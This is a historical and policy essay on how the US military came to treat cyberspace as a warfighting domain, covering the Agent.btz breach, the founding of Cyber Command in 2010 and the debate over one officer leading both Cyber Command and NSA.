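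The Air Force was also still working out what the new command would do. Convertino and his coauthors wrote that the service needed to explain more clearly what airmen do in cyberspace and how they do it as fighters. In September 2007, nearly two years after the mission statement, more than 65 of the service's experts met to discuss how to train people for the work.

The plan collapsed in 2008, largely because of mistakes in handling nuclear weapons and parts. In August 2007, a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Barksdale. The military then discovered that it had also sent nuclear missile parts to Taiwan by mistake. In June 2008, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates removed Wynne and the Air Force's top general, Michael Moseley. Their successors stopped the transfer of people and units to the cyber command in August and abandoned the plan for a major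 cyber command in October. They created a major command for nuclear forces instead and assigned cyberspace to a smaller organization, the 24th Air Force, which opened in 2009 under Air Force Space Command.

The nuclear failures probably explain most of this. Because of them, the cyber command lost its main sponsor, and the new leaders had a more urgent problem, which involved some of the same bases and headquarters. The other services' objections and the prospect of a joint command for the whole department presumably made the plan easier to give up.

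### The domain becomes department policy

The idea of a cyberspace domain survived the Air Force's plan. In 2010 William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, published "Defending a New Domain" in *Foreign Affairs*. He announced that the Pentagon had formally recognized cyberspace as a domain of warfare, and argued that cyberspace, though man-made, was as critical to military operations as land, sea, air and space. The article introduced the idea to a large audience outside the military just as Cyber Command was beginning work.

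In July 2011 the Defense Department released its first public strategy for cyberspace. The department's summary, *DOD Releases First Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace*, lists treating cyberspace as an "operational domain" as the first measure. Other measures include sensors and software to stop malicious code before it does damage, and closer work with allies and private companies. According to WYSO's *Pentagon Strategy Prepares For War In Cyberspace* (2011), the department assumed that cyberattacks would be a significant part of any future conflict and reserved the right to respond to serious ones, possibly with military force.

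The department had reason to choose "operational", a milder word than Kass's "warfighting", because critics were accusing it of militarizing the internet. Lynn replied at the strategy's launch that having strong network defenses militarized cyberspace no more than having a navy militarized the ocean.

Joint Publication 3-12, the Joint Chiefs' manual on cyberspace operations, followed in February 2013. It was secret at first, but the Defense Department released a redacted version in 2014. The manual replaces the categories of attack, defense and exploitation with offensive operations, defensive operations and the running of the department's own networks. It also divides cyberspace into three layers.

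The physical network layer is the equipment, such as cables, routers and servers, along with its location. The logical network layer is the arrangement of software and data that makes the equipment useful. A website belongs to this layer because it can have one address while its files are stored on servers in several countries. The cyber-persona layer consists of the identities people use online, such as email accounts and usernames. One person can have many identities, and an identity can be shared by several people.

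The layers help a planner be specific about how to attack a target. Suppose an enemy uses a website to recruit fighters. A commander could destroy a server at the physical layer, but this may have no effect if there are copies elsewhere. The commander could instead corrupt the site's software at the logical layer. Taking over the administrator's account, at the persona layer, might be enough to shut the site down.

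Each choice also raises different legal questions. Cyberspace has no visible borders, but the Heritage Foundation's *National Defense and the Cyber Domain* points out that its hardware is always inside some state, which has sovereignty over it. The server in this example might be in a friendly country.

### What the label changes

When the Pentagon calls something a domain, the military treats it differently out of habit, though no law gives it a commander or a budget. Kelley describes a domain as a place where the military provides doctrine, training and the other necessities for war, and says each service "jealously covets" its own.

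The first effect of calling cyberspace a domain was to strengthen the case for giving the networks a commander. Rumsfeld's plan to "fight the net" had already implied that they needed one, and the new label described them as a place where enemies operate. A combatant command must have a broad and continuing mission involving several services, and operating in a domain plainly met that test. It would have been difficult to say the same of one of five techniques of information operations.

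The domain label also affected training. The 2006 strategy treated the shortage of consistently trained personnel as a risk and called for common standards across the department. The 2011 strategy used the phrase "organize, train, and equip", the usual description of the armed services' job. The services were now supposed to produce network specialists the way they produce pilots and submarine crews, rather than leave this to each base's computer office.

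The same distinction affects funding. A computer office asks for funds to buy and repair equipment, and it competes with other support services. A service that has to supply trained units can also ask for posts, schools and weapons. Priechenfried (2017), a Marine officer, agrees in his thesis *Untying Our Hands* that treating cyber capabilities as military ones helps with resources. But he thinks it has a drawback, because domestic law, treaties and customary international law limit the use of military power. He suggests making cyber activity a separate instrument of national power, legally distinct from armed attack.

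### One intrusion handled in three ways

Kelley describes Titan Rain, a series of intrusions in 2003 that investigators traced to three routers in China's Guangdong province. An intruder needed less than half an hour to break in and left an almost undetectable way to return. Suppose a similar intruder gets into a server that schedules cargo flights for an air base, and an administrator notices data leaving it at night.

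If this is treated as an IT fault, the base's computer office handles it. The administrator disconnects the server, wipes it, installs the missing security fix and restores the data from a backup. The office counts this as a success if the server is working again by morning. This is quick and cheap, and may be all a minor case needs. But wiping the server also erases much of the evidence, and nobody has checked whether the intruder used a stolen password to reach other bases. The flights also go without their scheduling system for a night.

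If the intrusion is an intelligence matter, analysts want the server left alone, even though this lets the intruder keep reading the flight schedules until they finish. They watch which files he copies, collect samples of his software and compare the traffic with other intercepted communications. They may learn who he works for and which other systems he has entered. They may also share what they learn with only a small group, in case a sudden change at the base warns him.

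If it is an operation in a domain, a commander starts by asking what the server is for. She learns that the base is sending equipment to a crisis overseas in three days. She keeps the server running but moves the most sensitive flights to another system. She sends a team to look for the same software on every other network that handles transport, and orders the fix installed on all of them by a deadline. She may also ask for permission to disrupt the computer the intruder is working from. The analysts watch him for two days, and then the team removes him before the aircraft leave.

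The commander has used both the administrator's and the analysts' methods, but has fitted them to the needs of the flights. She could still remove the intruder too early and lose useful intelligence, or leave him there too long. The approach also depends on someone having authority over all the networks involved, which no officer below the head of Strategic Command had in 2008.

### The case against the domain

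Martin Libicki, a researcher at RAND, made the best-known case against the doctrine in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012). He mocks the belief that cyberspace is the new high ground of warfare, "the one domain to rule them all", and thinks it misrepresents both cyberspace and what militaries can do there.

He explained his reasoning more clearly in his 2009 book, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, where he wrote that "there is, in the end, no forced entry in cyberspace". A tank can drive through a wall whatever the owner does, but a hacker can enter a computer only if its software or its users let him, so the owner can stop the attack by fixing the weakness instead of fighting. On this view, defense is mostly engineering, and a military that thinks of cyberspace as territory will put too much effort into repelling enemies. It is also hard to see what "superiority" in cyberspace,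 the main goal of the 2006 strategy, would mean, because controlling one's own network does not give access to the enemy's.

*Review of Martin Libicki's Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), on the security blog TaoSecurity, rejects Libicki's claim about forced entry. The reviewer asks whether a building's owners are vulnerable only "to the extent they want to be" when a soldier destroys the door with a rocket. He adds that a computer system's owner can do everything possible and still depend on a flawed program that only its vendor can repair.

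The reviewer is right about flaws that the owner does not know about or cannot fix, and Libicki is right about cases like Solar Sunrise, where a fix had been available for weeks. But even the reviewer's example does not show that soldiers are needed, because a vendor who repairs a program is also doing engineering.

According to *misleading cyber metaphors* (2015), a blog post by a former National War College teacher, Libicki also asked why the military had rushed to create a command for cyberspace but had not created one for the radio spectrum, which it also needs everywhere. In a later article, Libicki (2014) argued that nothing about cyberspace suggests it will change war nearly as much as aircraft did.

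Other critics object to the word "domain." Squadron Leader Paul Withers of Britain's Royal Air Force notes that cyberspace lacks the explicit physical properties of the other domains, which makes its classification controversial. The Dupuy Institute summarizes an argument by Erik Heftye that the word implies all five domains are equivalent in nature and importance. He fears that dividing war into such unlike categories could make it harder for the services to fight together, although the categories were meant to help them do so. The Strategy Bridge article adds that the military adopted the term without defining it, even though in law a domain is a territory that somebody owns or rules.

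Some defenders of the doctrine deny that natural and man-made domains differ sharply, because networks rely on the electromagnetic spectrum, which nobody made, and people need machines to fight in the air or at sea. Kelley's defense is more practical. He thinks the military must clearly agree that cyberspace is a domain before it can decide who does what there, and that its adversaries' behavior makes this agreement necessary. Calling cyberspace a domain could help the military assign those roles even if cyberspace is not much like land or sea.

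In *What's in a Name?* (2020), the political scientist Jordan Branch uses American strategy and doctrine documents to study how the word "domain" influenced the government. He calls "cyberspace domain" a foundational metaphor, meaning one that a label implies without anybody stating it. Once people call cyberspace a domain, it seems natural to ask who defends it and which forces belong there. Branch concludes that this language was essential to expanding the military's role in cybersecurity, and that particular interests within the Defense Department used it to support the creation of Cyber Command.

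The Air Force's conduct fits the second half of that conclusion well, but the word "essential" is harder to accept. The department gave network defense to a combatant command in 1999, five years before the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain. Information was a domain in 2001 but never got a command. The Air Force used the word "domain" more eagerly than anyone and still lost the command it had planned. The label probably made a joint command easier to justify, but officials also needed a reason to create it. An intrusion into the military's classified networks in late 2008 gave them a strong reason.

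## The decision to create Cyber Command, 2008 to 2010

Gates had started moving toward a joint command months before anyone discovered that intrusion. In May 2008, the same month his deputy defined cyberspace for the whole department, Gates ordered a review of how the military organized its cyber work. On 2 October he indicated that he wanted a sub-unified command under a four-star officer. NSA found the malware about three weeks later, so the discovery cannot have given him the idea, though it probably helped him carry it out.

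That same October, just as Gates was settling on a joint headquarters, the Air Force backed away from its own cyber command, which had been the most obvious competitor to a joint one.

### Why a sub-unified command

Warner writes that modest successes by the attack unit (JFCC-NW) and the defensive unit (JTF-GNO) helped convince Gates that a single commander could and should run both.

Both units already reported to Strategic Command, but Gates also received advice that the command had too many missions. Its commander had to divide attention among computer networks, nuclear forces and other missions.

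A full combatant command would have removed cyberspace from Strategic Command altogether, as this advice alone might suggest, but it would have required the President's approval and a new staff for budgets, logistics and administration. The two existing units had only a few hundred headquarters posts between them. Gates could authorize a sub-unified command himself, and Strategic Command could continue to handle much of the paperwork. An article on the U.S. Army's website calls such a command an "intermediate goal" on the way to a full one.

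The commander's four-star rank was important too. Combatant commanders, who also have four stars, had resented taking orders from the two-star general who ran the first task force. In *Lynn Notes Cyber Command's Significance* (2010), a Defense Department news story, Deputy Secretary William Lynn points out that a four-star commander could deal with the combatant commands as an equal.

### Malware in the classified networks

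The malicious program had been circulating on the internet for months. By June 2008 it had reached the military computers of a NATO government, and a researcher at the Finnish security company F-Secure had named it Agent.btz. The fullest account of how the Americans found it is Nakashima (2011), *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, a Washington Post article based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and other people who knew about the operation.

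Agent.btz spread through thumb drives. When somebody plugged an infected drive into a computer, the program copied itself onto the computer and then onto any other drive people used with it. The military kept its classified networks separate from the internet, but people carried files between the two on the same drives, so the program could reach the classified networks too. There it searched for documents to steal and sent out a signal, known as a beacon, to get instructions from a master computer on which files to take and how to send them.

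In October 2008 an NSA analyst noticed Agent.btz's beacon, a signal coming from SIPRNet, the network that the Defense and State departments use for secret material. The analyst belonged to a small team that NSA had set up two years earlier to look for suspicious activity on secure networks. Agent.btz had also infected JWICS, the network for top-secret intelligence. Lynn later said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE* that until then the Defense Department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

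On the afternoon of Friday 24 October, Richard Schaeffer, NSA's senior official for protecting computer systems, was in a briefing with President Bush when an aide handed him a note about the breach. At 4:30 Schaeffer told NSA's director, the Army general Keith Alexander. That evening the agency informed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy secretary of defense and senior members of Congress.

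The analysts worked through the night on a fix. Since Agent.btz was sending out requests for instructions, they planned to reply themselves with a command to shut down. First they had to make sure this would not disrupt the software that commanders in Afghanistan and Iraq were using. On Saturday they loaded a server onto a truck, drove it to a nearby DISA office and tried the fix there. Agent.btz went dormant on the test machine.

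### Operation Buckshot Yankee

Removing the program from every other machine took much longer. The military called this work Operation Buckshot Yankee, and JTF-GNO did most of it. Administrators had to disconnect each infected computer, clean it and reformat its hard drive. Strategic Command raised the alert level for military networks, and in November the department banned thumb drives worldwide. Many officers in the field resented the ban because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports on their operations.

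NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit, which collects intelligence from foreign networks, also looked for Agent.btz outside the military's systems. It found new variants and helped the defenders prepare for them before they reached military computers. Alexander cited this experience to argue that the planned command should be able to use NSA's foreign intelligence to defend military networks.

The attack unit, JFCC-NW, proposed going further and offered ways to disable Agent.btz on networks outside the military, including some in other countries. Senior officials refused because Agent.btz appeared to be a spying tool, and they did not think espionage justified such an aggressive response.

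The rate of new infections fell in early 2009. According to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010), the cleanup took almost 14 months, and the department kept the ban on thumb drives until February 2010.

The cleanup was slow partly because nobody knew what was on the networks. General Kevin Chilton ran Strategic Command, which had been responsible for defending them for six years. He asked how many computers the department had and how they were configured, and it took more than a month to get an answer. Lynn later put the total at seven million devices on 15,000 networks.

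Agent.btz was also fairly ordinary malware. It was a variant of a three-year-old worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk in 2007. Administrators could have slowed it by turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a newly connected drive. As with Solar Sunrise ten years earlier, basic precautions might have prevented the intrusion.

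The incident changed how senior officers thought about cyberspace. Chilton said in 2009 that a year earlier they had treated it as the business of "the sys-admin guy" and that it now had commanders' attention. The department made security training and software updates mandatory and sped up installation of a new system for detecting threats on individual computers.

### What remained uncertain

Lynn made the breach public in his 2010 article, *Defending a New Domain*. He writes that a foreign intelligence agency put malicious code on a flash drive, and that the breach began when someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He calls it the most significant breach of American military computers ever.

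Other officials were less certain about almost all of this. Nakashima's sources thought an American in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, had probably used a thumb drive at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified machine. If so, the military may have picked up a program that was already spreading widely, without anyone aiming it at that base. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

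They also disagreed about who wrote the program. American officials suspected Russia's intelligence service almost from the beginning, and Russia called the accusation groundless. Some former officials thought Russian criminals might have written it to steal anything they could sell. Others were sure that somebody had aimed it at the Defense Department. An officer who worked on the cleanup told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but was unsure who was responsible this time.

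When Shachtman questioned Lynn about his claim, Lynn said the program was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" and refused to describe the evidence. He agreed that the program was not the most capable threat, but argued that this supported his point, because a weak program had still compromised the department's networks.

The evidence for espionage grew a few years later. Information Security Buzz's *How Turla And "Worst Breach Of U.S. Military Computers In History" Are Connected* (2014) reports that the security company Kaspersky found a connection between Agent.btz and Turla, a long-running spying campaign. But the connection does not prove that the same people wrote both programs, or that they meant Agent.btz for American military computers.

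It is also unclear whether the intruders gained anything. Nakashima's sources said there was no evidence that Agent.btz had reached its master computer or delivered any secret documents. The classified networks had so little contact with the internet that the program may have been unable to send anything out. Lynn's description of the breach as the most significant ever is therefore best read as a judgment about where the program got in rather than what it took.

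### The orders of November 2008 and June 2009

Gates made his first formal change during the cleanup. Inside Defense's *Gates Directs Realignment of Military Cyberwarfare Shops* describes a memo of 12 November 2008 in which he gave JFCC-NW, the attack unit, immediate operational control of JTF-GNO, the defensive unit. JTF-GNO stayed in Arlington but now took orders from Alexander, who ran both JFCC-NW and NSA.

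This quickly put one officer, under the head of Strategic Command, in charge of both attack and defense. The arrangement was awkward because DISA's director, a three-star general, now answered to another three-star general for part of his work.

Gates stayed on as secretary when Barack Obama became President in January 2009. He ordered the new command on 23 June in a memo titled *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009). The memo does not mention Buckshot Yankee, which was still secret. Gates wrote that the department's growing dependence on cyberspace, combined with more threats and vulnerabilities, had created a new risk. He wanted a command that had the necessary technical ability and focused on integrating cyberspace operations.

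Gates told Strategic Command to close both older units before the new command reached full capability. Alexander was to get a fourth star and run Cyber Command while remaining director of NSA, an arrangement known as the "dual-hat". DISA's director would no longer lead a task force, but he would still run his agency and continue to give the command technical help. Under Gates's plan, if NSA's director left, Cyber Command's deputy commander would run the command and NSA's deputy director would run the agency until a new officer arrived to fill both jobs.

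Gates wrote that the memo reinforced Strategic Command's authority over cyberspace but did not expand it. He was moving existing powers down to a new headquarters, which was easier than asking the President for new ones. But he also made the other commanders, the services and the agencies responsible for following Cyber Command's directions on operating and defending their networks. This authority was permanent and came from the secretary, whereas the Navy had resisted even a weaker version in 1998.

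The Pentagon was cautious in public, saying the day after Gates signed the order that the command would focus solely on military networks (Miles 2009, *Gates Establishes New Cyber Subcommand*). Gates's order also said the command must be able to support civil authorities. The two statements are compatible if civilian agencies have to ask for the support, but they left open how far the command's role might eventually expand.

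### Building the headquarters

The military announces two stages in the creation of a command. Initial operational capability means it can begin work, and full operational capability means it can carry out its whole mission. Gates wanted the first by October 2009 and the second by October 2010, with a plan delivered to him by 1 September 2009. The implementation plan that Strategic Command eventually used, dated 25 January 2010, listed 13 tasks that the new command had to complete, including opening an operations center and taking over the staff and functions of the two older units.

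By then the first deadline had passed. Gates could create the command without Congress, but the Senate had to confirm Alexander as a four-star general, and that took until May 2010. Senators and others had questions about one officer running both a military command and the country's largest intelligence agency. Chilton later blamed the confirmation process for the delay. Gates kept the second deadline, so the year he had allowed between the two stages shrank to just over five months.

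Cyber Command reached initial capability on 21 May 2010. According to U.S. Strategic Command's *USCYBERCOM Announcement Message* (2010), Alexander's headquarters combined the staffs of the two older units, JFCC-NW and JTF-GNO. It took over JFCC-NW's work at once and began to merge it with JTF-GNO's, while JTF-GNO remained in existence under Alexander's control. To help the two groups work together, JTF-GNO's deputy commander also took charge of Cyber Command's current operations.

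Cyber Command's most important new part was its joint operations center, which ran around the clock. It combined the people who watched military networks with those who monitored threats and supported operations overseas. Staff in one center could now watch the networks, plan a response to a crisis and give orders to subordinate forces.

Cyber Command expected to act mainly through units from each of the services and to place liaison officers with the other combatant commands. If it could not settle a dispute with one of those commands, the dispute went to Strategic Command.

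Other parts were still mostly plans. An intelligence center was due by the time the command reached full capability, and larger support teams for the combatant commands would come "as resources become available". Strategic Command admitted that the new headquarters could not yet handle all its own administration. Lynn expected about 1,000 people to work there, most of them from the existing task forces. He also said that the military's abilities in cyberspace had outpaced its policies.

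The defensive unit then moved from Virginia to Maryland. JTF-GNO closed on 7 September 2010, and Cyber Command at Fort Meade took over its people and operations, according to Carden's *JTF-CND to JTF-CNO to JTF-GNO to CYBERCOM* (2010).

### Chilton asks for more time

Two weeks later, on 21 September, Chilton advised Gates to wait until Cyber Command could carry out its assigned missions with "acceptable risk" before declaring full capability, instead of declaring it on 1 October. His memo, *Full Operational Capability of US Cyber Command* (2010), was not public at the time.

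Chilton listed six things the command had to do. It had to direct the operation of military networks, protect them with ordinary defenses, and protect them with active defenses, which search for intruders and block attacks as they happen. It also had to plan defensive operations beyond those networks, carry out attacks, and give other commanders defensive and offensive options for their own war plans. He acknowledged progress but did not think it was enough, and he wrote that the military did not have enough trained forces for the last three tasks.

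Chilton's other immediate concern was that Alexander did not have enough authority for all of his missions. Chilton called approval of an operation named Gladiator Phoenix "the necessary first step" toward operating and defending the networks successfully. He also worried about the department's search for savings and offered to report on how the cuts might affect the command.

He did think the headquarters staff was "mission capable". The command had a joint staff, a working operations center and an effective way of directing its existing missions, and it had taken over JTF-GNO's work. He promised that within 30 days he would send Gates a list of what remained to be done.

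### Full capability

Gates gave the command one more month. It reached full operational capability on 31 October 2010, and the department announced this on 3 November in a statement reprinted in the Atlantic Council's *Cyber Command Achieves Full Operational Capability* (2010). The department based the declaration on the command having completed "a number of critical tasks".

The command was still short of people. Warner writes that the two older units brought just over 500 posts, while planners had projected that the headquarters would need more than 900 for its larger mission. The larger figure was for a later budget year, so the two are not exactly comparable. By the end of 2011 the command had a staff of 750 and a budget of $155 million, according to Nakashima.

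The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had named the units that would work for Cyber Command and had set up headquarters for the purpose, but the department had not yet assigned the units to the command. Gates's 2009 order had required them to be "in place and functioning" before Cyber Command reached full capability. Alexander did not receive operational control of them until late 2010. This gap was more serious than the unfilled posts at Fort Meade because he planned to conduct most operations through these units.

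Cyber Command also lacked the authority to protect civilian networks, although the military depended on commercial networks to move troops and supplies, and its contractors kept weapons designs on their own computers. The Department of Homeland Security was responsible for protecting civilian networks. Lynn compared the arrangement to hurricane relief, in which the military provides helicopters and transport but the Federal Emergency Management Agency is in charge.

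Some officers wanted more freedom to act than this. In 2009 Pentagon officials began drafting an order for Gladiator Phoenix that would let the military defend its networks anywhere in the world. Early drafts also covered critical private systems in the United States. Under the draft, the military could respond only to a hostile act that threatened imminent death, serious injury or major damage, and could do only what was necessary to stop the attack. An official told Nakashima that if an attack came from a computer known to belong to the Chinese army, the military might disable the computer but would not make it explode and kill somebody.

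Other parts of the government objected. The Justice Department did not want to create a precedent for military action on domestic networks, and the CIA did not want the military operating on its foreign territory. The State Department feared that the military might disrupt a server in a friendly country without asking. Homeland Security wanted to keep its leading role. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought Cyber Command and Strategic Command were asking for "way too much authority" to act alone inside the United States.

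The department signed the order in February 2011, more than three months after it had declared the command fully capable. The rules limited the military to defending its own networks and required the President's permission to go outside them. In October 2010 the Pentagon had agreed to work with Homeland Security on the country's cybersecurity. But Alexander said in April 2011 that he still could not see an attack on critical civilian infrastructure as it happened, or stop it. Other departments did not want him to have that power, so more time would not have fixed this.

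### Why leaders declared it ready

One reason was the deadline, which Gates had set 16 months earlier. Cyber Command was also already defending the military's networks, whatever its official status, and it couldn't return that work to JTF-GNO because the department had dissolved it.

Leaders also had little reason to expect waiting to solve the remaining problems quickly. The services had to supply trained people, Congress had to pay for them, and the White House and other departments had to agree on what the command could do. Alexander would probably have more influence with all of them as the head of a finished command than as the head of an unfinished one.

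Chilton and the department also used different standards. Chilton asked whether the command could perform all six of its missions, and by that standard it was not ready, while the department asked whether it had completed the tasks in its plan. Warner, in a separate history of how the command reached full capability, concludes that declaring a command fully capable is a policy judgment. No fixed number of people or powers makes a command fully capable, so the leaders who want the command have to decide when it has enough.

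The problem with this approach is that "full operational capability" sounds like a technical finding. A member of Congress who read the November 2010 announcement would not have known that the responsible combatant commander had advised against it six weeks earlier. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the command's November 2010 operating plan. *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011) found that the plan described the command's relationships only in general terms and that the services needed more detail to organize and train their forces.

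Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in 2014, told Congress that the command's builders had cut staffing "to the bone" and sacrificed support functions to add operational abilities as fast as possible. Cyber Command could start with so little staff and support partly because it was next door to NSA, planned from the start to use NSA's expertise, and was run by the same officer.

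## One officer for Cyber Command and NSA, 2005 to 2026

The dual-hat arrangement, in which one officer runs both Cyber Command and NSA, continued an older practice. For about five years before the command opened in 2010, NSA's director also ran a military unit for attack (JFCC-NW), and DISA's director also ran one for defense (JTF-GNO). When Cyber Command replaced both units, only NSA's director still held two posts.

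Senior officers often hold two posts. *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of the head of European Command, who also commands NATO's military operations. Those posts are both at military headquarters, but the dual-hat puts one officer in charge of a military command and an intelligence agency with customers outside the Defense Department. The command and the agency often want different things from the same foreign network.

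Defense officials told GAO that the dual-hat let the new command start work sooner by using NSA's tools and infrastructure, and that it put one person in charge of the department's efforts in cyberspace. The command would presumably need NSA's tools less as it built its own, but the reason for having a single leader would remain. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, writes that the overlap was meant to be temporary. If so, Gates's 2009 order gave little sign of it, since it already provided for a successor who would hold both jobs.

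### What Cyber Command borrowed

The most valuable thing NSA could lend was access, meaning a working way into a foreign network. A command starting from nothing might have needed months or years to get into each network it might have to disrupt.

NSA also lent tools and infrastructure. A tool is often a program that exploits one flaw in one product, and it can become useless once the vendor fixes the flaw. Infrastructure includes the computers that operators route their traffic through so that the victim cannot trace it to Fort Meade. It takes time to build because each computer has to look unconnected to the American government and to the other computers.

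The command also used NSA's buildings, drew on its staff, tested software in its facilities and shared its training courses. NSA officials told GAO that the agency spent some of its own resources on capabilities for the command. An agreement between NSA and Strategic Command, then Cyber Command's parent command, set out the costs.

The distinction between Title 10 and Title 50 still applied. NSA's analysts could share what they knew about a network, but Cyber Command needed military orders to use NSA's access to damage that network as a military operation. The officer in charge could not avoid that requirement by switching roles, but he could bring both staffs together early.

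### Which decisions meet in one person

The officer who leads Cyber Command and NSA is also chief of the Central Security Service, which links NSA with the codebreaking units of the armed services. The current holder answers to both the Secretary of Defense and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post article.

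Much of the work in each post, such as protecting the government's codes at NSA or keeping military networks running at Cyber Command, has little to do with the other post. The dual-hat arrangement matters most when both organizations need the same thing. The officer may have to decide whether Cyber Command can use a tool that NSA also relies on, or which organization gets the time of NSA's few experts on a particular country. If someone breaks into a military network, the officer decides whether to recommend expelling the intruder or watching them.

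He doesn't always make the final decision. The President or the secretary must approve some operations, and NSA's intelligence priorities come partly from outside the Defense Department. But his superiors usually start from his recommendation, which he makes after weighing the two sides.

### Keeping an access or spending it

The hardest of these decisions is how to use access that both organizations want. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds Tension Between NSA, CYBERCOM in Dual-Hat System* explains that Cyber Command may want to disable an enemy network that NSA would rather leave running to learn more.

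Suppose NSA has spent two years inside the network that a hostile navy uses to schedule fuel and repairs. NSA's analysts can tell each week which ships are ready for sea. A regional commander expects a crisis and asks Cyber Command to shut the network down for three days so the ships cannot leave port in time. The only way in is through the administrator's account that NSA has been using.

Cyber Command's planners estimate that the shutdown would delay the ships by about two days, because their crews would have to arrange fuel by telephone. NSA's analysts reply that the navy's technicians would look for the cause, find the account and close it. The United States would then lose its view of the fleet during the crisis, when the commander most wants to know where the ships are going. If NSA used the same tool to get into the networks of the country's air force, the technicians might find it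 there too.

The two staffs then look for an option that sacrifices less. NSA could set up another route into the network with a different tool, and leave it unused while Cyber Command uses up the original one. Cyber Command could alter a few fuel orders so that they look like clerical errors, which would cause less delay but might go unnoticed. They could also wait in case the crisis passes, but a routine software update could close the access next week and leave both organizations with no way into the network.

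Under the dual-hat, one officer can hear both staffs and make a recommendation the same day. If NSA and Cyber Command had separate leaders who disagreed, officials told GAO, the dispute might have to go to the Secretary of Defense, the director of national intelligence or both. That could take longer than the commander has. But the secretary would then hear the case against a proposed attack from someone whose only job was intelligence, whereas under the dual-hat he may hear it only from an officer who has already rejected it.

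A single leader also does not guarantee a quick decision or one that favors the military. Ashton Carter, Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, complained that intelligence agencies delayed operations against the Islamic State, even though one officer ran both NSA and Cyber Command at the time.

### The review group of 2013

The first prominent proposal to separate the posts came out of a surveillance scandal. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. President Obama appointed five outside experts to review the government's intelligence work, and in December they recommended that different people run NSA and Cyber Command and that NSA's next director be a civilian.

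The group was more concerned with what NSA had become than with how well Cyber Command worked. It wanted NSA to concentrate on foreign intelligence, and noted that military doctrine does not normally put an intelligence organization in control of combat.

The White House rejected separate leaders before it published the group's report. It said two leaders would need elaborate procedures to coordinate and might build the same capabilities twice. Admiral Michael Rogers succeeded Alexander in both posts the following spring.

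### Obama, McCain and the law of 2016

By 2016 the administration was moving toward separate leaders for Cyber Command and NSA. Carter and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, both favored the change. Cyber Command had grown by then, and all 133 of its planned teams reached initial operational capability that October.

Senator John McCain, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected at a hearing in September. He said the administration had not consulted the committee and should not rush such a change in its last months. He also promised to oppose any nominee to run NSA who was not also nominated to run Cyber Command, a serious threat because such nominations go through his committee.

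Congress then used Section 1642 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017 to set conditions on any separation. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must both certify that ending the dual-hat arrangement will not create unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness. Before that, the department must assess how far the command depends on NSA and whether each organization could do its job alone.

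The law also set six conditions. NSA and Cyber Command must each have enough infrastructure for their own needs. The command must have reliable systems to plan and control operations and keep them from interfering with one another. It must have tools and weapons that can achieve the required effects, and the means to collect intelligence and prepare for operations inside foreign networks. It must be able to train its people, test its software and rehearse its missions. The 133 teams, known as the Cyber Mission Force, must reach full operational capability.

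This test favors keeping the dual-hat because the certification is about harm to Cyber Command, and nobody has to certify that the existing arrangement does not harm NSA.

Obama signed the act in December 2016 but disagreed with this part of it. He said that NSA and Cyber Command should each have a leader devoted to its own mission, while the two continued to share what they had built together. He also criticized the conditions as an unnecessary burden. His statement, made four weeks before he left office, had no effect.

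Three years later, in the act for fiscal year 2020, Congress made the conditions stricter. Cyber Command now needed enough accesses as well as tools, and the ability to develop or acquire both itself. Its teams also had to show they could carry out their missions. This was a sensible addition, because the department had declared the whole command fully capable in 2010, when it was still short of people and authority.

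### The case for one leader

In 2017 GAO published the fullest public account of what defense officials thought of the dual-hat. It interviewed officials and sent questions to 25 parts of the Defense Department, including the services, combatant commands and agencies. Fourteen gave complete answers to the questions about the dual-hat, nine provided only background, and two did not reply. Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* warns that the results convey only the department's perspective. The State Department and the CIA, for example, also use NSA's intelligence and might have answered differently.

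Two House committees had told the Defense Department to assess the dual-hat by November 2016, but it never did, because officials believed that Section 1642 had made the assessment unnecessary. GAO disagreed. In April 2017 the department still had not decided whether to end the arrangement. Nextgov's *GAO* (2017) reports that the department officially supported a split once Cyber Command was mature enough, with no firm date. Both accounts can be true, since the department could support an eventual split without having decided to carry one out.

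Officials who favored the dual-hat mostly argued that it was faster, because NSA and Cyber Command could take a disagreement to one leader instead of sending it up two chains of command. The benefit must vary a lot. An operation that takes a year to prepare loses little from a week's delay in the final decision, but a defender who finds an intruder at night may have only hours.

They also said the dual-hat had improved cooperation and saved money. Senior leaders in each organization could see how the other worked, and the two shared buildings, equipment and training. Separate leaders could probably preserve much of this through written agreements, but in March 2017 NSA and Cyber Command had only a draft of the one meant to do so. Written agreements are also more useful for dividing office space than for settling how to use access to a particular network, because nobody can list every such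 case in advance.

Rogers told Congress in May 2017 that splitting the leadership of Cyber Command and NSA at that point would make both less effective. He had run them for three years and knew the work better than almost anyone, but he was also defending the arrangement under which he held both jobs.

### The case against it

The simplest objection is that the job may be too big for one person. Infobae puts NSA's staff at more than 30,000, and Cyber Command had its 133 teams in 2017. Officials from both organizations told GAO that the work could overwhelm a single leader as the command matured and ran more operations. Deputies can take over much of the work, but each works for only one organization, so neither can easily settle a dispute between NSA and Cyber Command. The decisions that justify the dual-hat are therefore among the hardest to delegate.

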